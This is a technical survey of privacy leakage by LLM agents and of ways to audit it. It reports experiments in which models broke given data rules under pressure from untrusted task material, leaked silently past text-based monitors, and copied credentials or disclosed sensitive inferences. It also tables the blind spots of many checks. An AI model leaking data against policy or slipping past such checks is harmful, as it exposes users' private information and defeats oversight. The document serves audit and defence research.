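$$\mathrm{Violation}=\mathrm{present}(d)\wedge\mathrm{generated}(d,f)\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{allow}(s,d,p,r,f)$$

The model has a piece of data $d$ in its context and writes it into field $f$ of a tool call. The policy does not allow data from source $s$ to go to destination $r$ in that field for purpose $p$. This rule depends on the data's source and the field it enters, as well as the purpose and destination.

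In their test, a model had to draft details for a product offer. It could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the policy did not allow these in the tool call. Some of the task material came from an untrusted source and included claims, worded with varying insistence, that the fields were required. They ran 24 sessions with each of five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Claude Sonnet (4.5 and 4.6), and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4.

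| What the instructions said about the customer's data | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four fields | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose and destination, whatever other material says | 8 of 30 |

The first row measures over-sharing, since the models had no rule to break. In the other rows, the model broke a rule it had been given in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest wording, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing and the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions, so a prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Sessions that leaked exposed an average of 3.25 of the four fields.

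The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never mentioned making an exception to the rule. A monitor that searched the text for such admissions would have missed all 26.

Haiku had the lowest leak rate, at 5 of 24 sessions, but the software could extract tool arguments from only 14 of its responses. It counted the other ten as clean because it had no arguments to search. Among the 14, the leak rate was 36%.

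An agent could also use a forbidden fact without copying it, for example by offering richer customers a more expensive product. Dong and colleagues tested two models for this by changing only the customer's income. The outputs differed almost every time, but they also differed whenever the researchers repeated a request with the same income. The product tier never changed. A tester who compared a single pair of outputs would have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of income.

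The experiment covers one invented task, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy, so its rates don't support a ranking of the models. The researchers captured the tool calls without sending them, so no data left the test. The 40 violations still show that permission to use a tool should not imply permission to send it everything in the context.

### Data that crosses between servers

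When an agent reads from one server and writes to another, each server's log shows a normal request. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to passwords and access keys in this situation when no attacker is involved. They connected agents to eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database and a browser, and planted fake credentials in the data. Each credential was a unique string, so a program could search for it in everything the agent later wrote.

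Some tasks, such as "copy everything", gave the agent no choice but to copy the credentials. The researchers separated these from tasks that asked for a summary, report or script, where the agent could have left the credentials out, and counted only copying in the second group as avoidable. Two independent annotators later sorted the tasks into the same two groups and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147.

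| Model | Tasks completed | Avoidable copying of credentials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.1% | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 92.2% | 41.3% |

Across 3,615 traces, the route the data took mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74% of tasks that moved data from a web page to local storage, but copied none when writing tests in a folder that happened to contain secrets. A database query can select particular columns, but a web page arrives whole, so the agent has to remove the secrets itself.

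A short privacy reminder changed little. Detailed instructions with examples cut GPT-5.4's avoidable copying from 13.9% to 0.3%, but MiniMax-M2.7 still copied credentials in 26.9% of its risky tasks, down from 50.9%. A small pilot tested a gate that tracked the planted strings and removed them before the agent wrote them elsewhere. The gate reduced unsafe runs from 79.5% to 51.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the riskiest route.

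String matching catches only exact copies. When a language model reviewed 150 traces that had passed string matching, it flagged 8% for disclosing something, and none of the flagged traces contained a complete credential.

### Harmless pieces that add up

Sometimes no single result contains anything sensitive. Lahjouji and Colaco use "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, and the calendar shows a lunch with Jason. The contacts list identifies Jason as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant combines these and tells the user's manager in the report that the user may be looking for another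 job.

They define such a case by three conditions. Let $I$ be the user's request, $o_i$ a single tool result, $M$ a set of results and $S$ the conclusion, and let $\vdash$ mean "supports with high confidence".

1. $S$ is sensitive.
2. $(I,\{o_i\})\nvdash S$ for every single result $o_i$.
3. $(I,M)\vdash S$ for some set $M$ of at least two results.

Any gate that labels results one at a time fails under the second condition, because it would correctly label each result "harmless". A rule against a known combination, like the one in the Bing policy, works only if the developer has foreseen that combination.

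In 1,000 test cases, six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed the task 98.0% of the time on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion 88.6% of the time. Four of them still disclosed it in 81.4% of cases when they reasoned before answering, and privacy instructions helped only slightly. These rates don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because the researchers started from a sensitive conclusion and put a piece of it in every result that the task required. The models had to read the pieces, but they could have left out the conclusion.

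The pieces may also be spread across different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of agents in which each holds part of a sensitive fact and gives apparently harmless answers, which an adversary collects. In one defence, each agent reasons about what the questioner may be trying to learn. This reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for legitimate requests. Having the agents consult one another before answering gave a better balance between preventing leaks and remaining useful.

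Small risks also accumulate for a single agent that remembers its user. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, created ten fictional people, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a doctor. A fact may be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. For each person, they measured

$$V_n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\max_{t\in T_a,\;k\le n}R(y_{t,k},a)$$

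$A$ is the set of facts that at least one task should leave out, and $T_a$ is the set of tasks that should leave out fact $a$. The model writes $n$ messages for each task, and $R$ is 1 if message $y_{t,k}$ reveals the fact and 0 otherwise. $V_n$ is the share of facts in $A$ that the model revealed at least once in a message that should have left them out. It never falls as the model writes more messages, which matches the user's situation because a recipient doesn't forget a fact when the next message omits it.

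GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote five messages for each task, the total rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different facts in response to the same prompt. A developer who tested one task once would have seen almost nothing wrong. With five messages per task, the other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. In one message to a financial aid office, a model mentioned a change in the user's blood pressure medication.

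CIMemories has no tools, and each task is a single message. GPT-5 also labelled which facts were appropriate, and this may favour it in the results. The researchers kept a label only when GPT-5 gave the same answer while playing each of three people with different attitudes to privacy. This limits the count to clear violations but leaves about 56 of the 147 facts unlabelled in a typical task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses another benchmark for its main tests, partly because of these missing labels and partly because some remembered facts make sense only alongside others.

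### A clean email at the end of the clinic run

Suppose the clinic assistant now leaves the reason out of its email but also blocks Thursday morning in the work calendar the user's team shares.

| Step | Tool call | What the assistant did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `calendar.list_events` | Read 14 entries from her personal calendar | Unneeded reading |
| 2 | `location.get_current` | Read her exact coordinates | More detail than the task needed |
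| 3 | `clinic.book_appointment` | Sent her home address in an optional field | Breaks data minimisation |
| 4 | `calendar.create_event` | Wrote "Physiotherapy, 9:00" in the work calendar | Shares health information without consent |
| 5 | `email.send` | Wrote "She will be in at about 10:30" | Complies |

The email is what she wanted, but her team lead can still learn the reason by opening the calendar. The earlier counts-as rules would miss this because rule R2 covers only health information sent through `email.send`. The contextual integrity norm N2 would catch it because it restricts what may reach her team lead by any route. The developer should therefore tie the rule to the recipient and have the gate work out who can read what each tool writes.

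The same comparison of what a check examines with what it leaves out applies to the other tests:

| Check | What it examines | What it misses | Sign of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a disclosure is acceptable | Its stated judgement | What it writes while doing the task | The final action contains an item that the model called inappropriate |
| Look for a refusal in the reply | The text | Tool calls in the same run | A forbidden call appears in the trace of a "refused" request |
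| Count forbidden tool calls | Attempts to use tools | Harmful text, and agents that pass by doing nothing | Many passing runs contain no tool calls |
| Review only the calls that took effect | Outcomes after the gate | Attempts that the gate stopped | The gate's log contains repeated denials |
| Read the final output | What the last recipient gets | Unneeded reading and earlier disclosures | A tool result or earlier call contains private data that the task did not need |
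| Check whether the agent may use the tool | The tool's name | What the agent puts in the arguments | A protected value from the context appears in a field |
| Inspect each server's log separately | One request at a time | Data copied from one server to another | The same planted string appears in a read and a later write |
| Search for exact strings | Literal copies | Paraphrases and hints | A reviewer finds disclosures in a sample of passed runs |
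| Label each tool result separately | One result | Conclusions that need several results | The output states something sensitive that no single result supports |
| Test each task once | One message | Leaks that accumulate or appear only sometimes | Repeated runs reveal different facts |

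## Auditing an agent's real data flows against its stated policy

Developers can run those tests before release, on invented data. An audit compares the recorded behaviour of an agent with the policy that its provider published. When the agent is already in use, the auditor can't choose the scenarios and has to work with whatever records exist. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the version of the policy that applied on the day of each run, along with the counts-as rules used to interpret it.
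2. Record the data crossing every boundary, from the user's message to the final recipient, and any consent given or withdrawn.
3. Label each flow with its data category, subject, recipient and purpose.
4. Check the labelled flows against the rules with a program.
5. Send the cases that the program cannot decide to a person.
6. Report the violations together with the number of undecided cases and the error rates of the labels and judgements.

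The first step can be difficult because several policies may apply to one run. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) point out in *AUDAGENT* that AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, has no privacy policy of its own. OpenClaw, a personal agent, has a short policy that refers users to the policies of the companies whose models it uses. An auditor of the clinic assistant might need the policies of the assistant's developer, the model's provider and the clinic.

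### Separating what a program can settle from what a person must judge

The fourth and fifth steps depend on knowing what can be determined from a log. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) developed a method for this in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, with US health privacy law in mind. They divide the basic statements in a policy into objective ones, such as "The hospital sent this message on 3 May", which a program can decide from records, and subjective ones, such as "An earlier reply was not feasible", which a person has to decide.

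Each basic statement is true, false or unknown in a given log. The program replaces the true and false ones with their values, simplifies the policy and returns what is left:

$$\mathrm{reduce}(\mathcal{L},\varphi)=\psi$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the log, $\varphi$ the policy and $\psi$ the remainder. Garg and colleagues proved that the program always finishes and that, however the log grows later, $\varphi$ holds exactly when $\psi$ does. The remainder contains only statements whose truth could not be determined from the log.

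In their worked example, the records department must answer a person's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. The program confirms the date, Bob's role and the recipient, then returns three questions for a human auditor. Did the message contain her medical record? Was it infeasible to answer on day 3? Was it infeasible on day 7, the only other time in the log before Bob's reply? The program's output also allows for a different reply that meets the rule before the deadline.

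A log can be incomplete in four ways, all of which occur with agents:

| Why the log has no answer | In the clinic example |
|---|---|
| The question needs judgement | Whether her request covered the medical reason |
| The event lies in the future | Whether the assistant will delete her coordinates |
| Somebody else holds the record | Whether the clinic passed on her phone number |
| Nobody recorded a past event | Whether she withdrew her permission in another chat |

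To see how the method would handle the clinic email, take the norm that health information may go to her team lead only if she agreed to pass it on. For every address $a$ and message $m$,

$$\mathrm{sent}(a,m)\;\rightarrow\;\neg\,\mathrm{lead}(a)\;\vee\;\neg\,\mathrm{health}(m)\;\vee\;\mathrm{agreed}(m)$$

If the assistant sent $m$ to $a$, then either $a$ is not her team lead's address, or $m$ contains no health information about her, or she agreed to pass it on. The remainder shrinks as information arrives:

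| Information available | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|
| The trace | The address is not her team lead's, or the email has no health information, or she agreed |
| The trace and the company directory | The email has no health information, or she agreed |
| Also a reader's verdict that physiotherapy is health information | She agreed |

The last question goes to a human auditor, along with the user's original request. The auditor can answer it without reading the other three tool calls. If the email had given only the arrival time, the check would have ended one step earlier, with the reader's verdict.

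This division suits agents because their rules mix facts that software records exactly, such as times and addresses, with judgements about free text. It also works when different companies hold the logs, since the auditor can run the program again on the remainder when the clinic's records arrive. How much work it saves depends on the policy. Garg and colleagues estimated that, of the health privacy law's 84 clauses on transmission, a program could settle every basic statement in 17 and at least 80% of them in another 24, leaving people more to do in the other 43.

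The method's weak point is that it never rechecks a statement it has settled from the log. In one example policy, the sender tags each message with the data it contains, and the program accepts the tags even though they may be wrong. In Alice's case, a person has to read the message. An agent's classifier can also mislabel data, so an auditor should record its labels as settled only for categories it rarely gets wrong, and leave the rest unknown.

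### Comparing a published policy with what the agent does

AudAgent, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, automates most of the procedure for a user who wants to check an agent on her own computer. Language models first turn a privacy policy into entries with five parts. This one is based on the policy of AutoGPT, an agent platform, with a retention period that the researchers assumed for illustration:

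```text
DATA TYPE     email address
COLLECTED     directly from the user
USED          when relevant to the task
SHARED WITH   Google Workspace
KEPT FOR      30 days
```

AudAgent then monitors the web traffic between the agent, the model and outside tools. Microsoft's Presidio detects personal data in the text, and AudAgent adds the other four labels from the trace. A small program for each data type checks the labels against the policy, and no person or language model takes part in the verdict. AudAgent treats as a violation any practice that the policy does not permit and any handling of a sensitive data type that the policy does not mention.

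The labels are much narrower than the words in the policy:

| Part of the policy | What AudAgent observes | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Whether the user or a tool supplied the data | Data that Presidio does not recognise |
| Use | Whether the data appears again later in the task | Use for the wrong purpose |
| Disclosure | Which tool received the data | Whom the tool's operator passes it to |
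| Retention | Time from collection to the latest appearance in the trace | Copies that a company stores without using |

The label for use is the weakest of these. Zheng and colleagues reduced purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" because published policies describe purposes vaguely, with phrases such as "to provide and improve our services". Data counts as relevant if it reappears in a later message or tool call. In the clinic run, "physiotherapy" reappears in the email to the team lead, so the disclosure itself would make the data relevant.

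The translation of the policy can also lose information. Four models read each policy, and AudAgent keeps a data category only if at least three of them found it. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and $m$ of $M$ models vote for an entry, the probability that it belongs in the policy is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2m-M}\right)^{-1}$$

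With $\alpha=0.8$ and three votes out of four, this gives 0.94. But models often miss the same things, as Zheng and colleagues partly acknowledge. Only DeepSeek found the "Temporary Chat Data" category in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so the vote wrongly discarded it. An auditor should have a person read the entries that only one model found.

In a demonstration of AudAgent, a user asked an agent to find more contact details for a friend, Bob. Anthropic's policy, which applied to the agent's model, allowed the collection and processing of Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. When the agent put Bob's email address into a web search, AudAgent flagged the search. Without the user's rule, the search would have passed, because an audit against a permissive policy finds few violations however the agent behaves.

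### Records outside the agent's trace

AudAgent can show that data reached a tool, but the tool's own code determines what happens next. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, examined this code in 10,655 MCP servers. Their program looked for sensitive values, such as passwords, access keys and phone numbers, and traced whether each could reach a log, a console, an outside request or the result a tool returns to the model. They counted any such path as a leakage risk. The program flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%.

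Most of these risks were on the server's own machine. In 1,110 servers, the code could write keys, passwords or other secrets to a log or console, and in 628 it could write ordinary personal data such as email addresses. Whether a log entry harms anyone depends on who can read the log. Only 43 servers had a path from a sensitive variable to an outside request or tool result, and 10 had one from a sensitive file. A path in the code does not prove that data ever travelled along it.

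The method ignores whether a recipient is appropriate. In one of the researchers' examples of a leak, a server puts its Brave search key in a request header. If the request goes to Brave, the server is only identifying itself to the service that issued the key. By contrast, a clinic server that printed every patient's phone number to a shared log would be a real problem, and the assistant's trace would show only a normal booking.

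Even when every party supplies its logs, the auditor still has to match them. The `email.send` tool in the clinic example has fields for an address, a subject and a body, but none for the task or session. Suppose the user had asked for two messages that morning and agreed to share a medical reason in only one. The email provider's log would not show which request each message belonged to, so the auditor could match the consent to the wrong email. A developer can give each run a number and have the gate store it with every call, even if the tool has no field for it. Matching these records with the clinic's would still depend on times and contents, which is unreliable when many patients book at once.

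### Agents working in realistic services

Several research groups have built realistic services in which to audit agents. In *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), agents work with six real programs, including an email server, a chat system and a calendar, all filled with invented data. *AgentPrivArena* converts 389 PrivacyLens scenarios into tasks in which the agent has to find the records itself, unlike in PrivacyLens. A run counts as a leak if two of three language models agree that the final action reveals at least one fact from PrivacyLens's list of sensitive items.

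They also tested a gate, which they call a runtime audit. After the agent reads something, a second model lists the information flows using the five parameters of contextual integrity. Before the agent sends anything, that model passes, generalises or blocks each item. The researchers tried three criteria for this decision:

| Protection | Runs with a leak, average of five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
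| A general privacy reminder | 43.0% |
| Gate: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% |
| Gate: does the task need this? | 19.7% |
| Gate: is this flow appropriate? | 17.8% |

Average helpfulness barely changed. Putting the three criteria in the agents' instructions, without the gate, reduced leaks only to 40.7% on average, though that comparison covered only four of the five agents. With the last criterion, the second model listed only 70.5% of the protected facts that the agents had read. The gate could not assess the rest, so listing more of these facts might help more than improving the criterion.

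AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Each task comes with a contract that lists the protected facts and the people who must not receive them. A violation occurs when at least one protected fact reaches a forbidden recipient. The judge, GPT-5.4, sees the contract and must identify the leaked value, its destination and the step at which it leaked. The agents do not see the contract. The researchers ran each task five times with 12 combinations of model and agent software, including these:

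| Model and software | Tasks with a leak in the first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The software around the model changed Claude Opus 5's rate by 11 points, so an audit report should identify that software as well as the model. The totals are weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also had a model reword the instructions to make leaks more likely without asking for protected facts. In one task, a recruiter asked for a hiring update that kept "the source wording",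 and an agent running GPT-6 Astra copied a note about a candidate's criminal record into an email to the hiring manager.

Agents protected familiar identifiers much better than other personal facts. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details but 84.7% of protected personal preferences. An auditor who searched the agents' messages only for card numbers would therefore miss most of the leaks.

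AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests whether web agents practise data minimisation. As Guo and colleagues describe it, an agent fails if it uses or discloses private information that its web task doesn't require. An agent can therefore fail through unnecessary use alone, even when that use would not breach an AgentCIScope contract, which covers only disclosure.

### Tests that allow one right answer

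A benchmark can avoid unreliable judges by fixing the right answer in advance. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this for six areas of EU law, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection. In the data protection tasks, an agent working for a car insurer can analyse dashcam videos using tools with settings such as `detect_faces` and `detect_voice`. For each request, the researchers listed the settings they considered unlawful, and a program marked a run as a violation if the agent's first response used any of them.

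The seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of runs. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant laws made little difference. Anyone with the list can reproduce these verdicts, which is an advantage over relying on a model's opinion. But the list reflects only one reading of the law. When a claims adjuster asks for an accident summary that includes "relevant audio events", detecting voices counts as unlawful, although the insurer might have a legal ground for it. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and present their results as a measure of tendency.

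The scoring also gives no credit for caution. Agents are instructed to call tools immediately without asking permission. The researchers discarded runs in which the agent did not call the required tool, so the results would exclude an agent that stopped to ask whether the driver had consented.

Consent changes the answer in one request, where the adjuster writes that Jane Doe has agreed to the processing of her facial data. That statement removes `detect_faces` from the list for that request. The benchmark accepts the statement without verification, whereas C-Trace would look for a recorded consent event.

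AgentCIScope sets its norms by having a language model judge each disclosure while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy. A fact is protected only if all three object. A human annotator reviewed 157 protected facts and agreed with the label on 94.3% of them. One disagreement was about telling hotel staff a guest's preferences, which could help them give better service. Preferences had a high leak rate, and some of those leaks may be disclosures that many people would welcome.

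Users differ in what they want an agent to disclose, but a test with one fixed norm records a violation even when the user asked for the disclosure. One remedy is to run each task twice, with and without the user's consent, and check that the agent's message changes. An agent that always withholds the information would pass only half of the test.

### How a judge's errors change the result

The audits differ in what decides a violation and in how the researchers checked those decisions:

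| Audit | What decides | Check against human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A program using Presidio's labels | Found 75% of the labelled personal data in one set of 100 texts and 52% in another |
| Wang and Zhang | Two of three language models | None yet |
| Guo and colleagues | One language model with a contract | Agreed with people on 46 of 50 tasks |
| Lichkovski and colleagues | A fixed list of settings | People wrote the original list |
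| Yan and colleagues | Analysis of program code | People confirmed 192 of 200 flagged servers |

AudAgent's figures show how much pattern matching can miss. Violations involving unlabelled data go uncounted, as in C-Trace's noise test. AgentSCOPE's keyword search found far fewer violations than its model judge. Yan and colleagues report no missed leaks in their check, but they sampled only servers the program had flagged, which could not have contained any. Estimating how many leaks the program missed would require checking servers it had passed.

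A judge's error rates can be used to correct a measured violation rate. Let $p$ be the true share of runs with a violation, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate $r$ and the corrected rate are

$$r=sp+f(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Guo and colleagues measured a leak rate of 45.0% for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's software, and the 50 tasks in their human check came from the same agent. The judge and the people disagreed on four tasks, but the agreement figure does not show whether these were missed leaks or false alarms. Suppose people had found leaks in 20 of the 50 tasks. The corrected rate then depends on the kind of error:

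| The four disagreements | Leaks caught, $s$ | Clean runs flagged, $f$ | Corrected leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four missed leaks | 80% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Two missed leaks and two false alarms | 90% | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Four false alarms | 100% | 13.3% | 36.5% |

With the same 92% agreement, the true rate could be anywhere from 36.5% to 56.3%, even before allowing for the small sample. An audit report should therefore give both error rates instead of a single agreement figure.

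Comparing two systems is also risky if one is harder to judge. Wang and Zhang's three judges agreed less often about runs with the contextual integrity gate, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether a generalised phrase still reveals the protected fact. The gate probably does reduce leaks, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. If the judges made no errors on the unprotected runs, they would have to miss 62% of the real leaks in the gated runs to account for the whole drop from 46.8% to 17.8%.

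False alarms matter more when violations are rare, as they hopefully are in ordinary use. If an agent breaks its policy in 10 of 1,000 runs, the judge in the middle row of the table catches nine of the violations but also flags 66 of the 990 clean runs, so the measured rate is 7.5% instead of 1%. A person can correct this by reading the 75 flagged runs. The tenth violation is among the 925 runs that passed, and a random sample of 50 of those would have about a 5% chance of including it.
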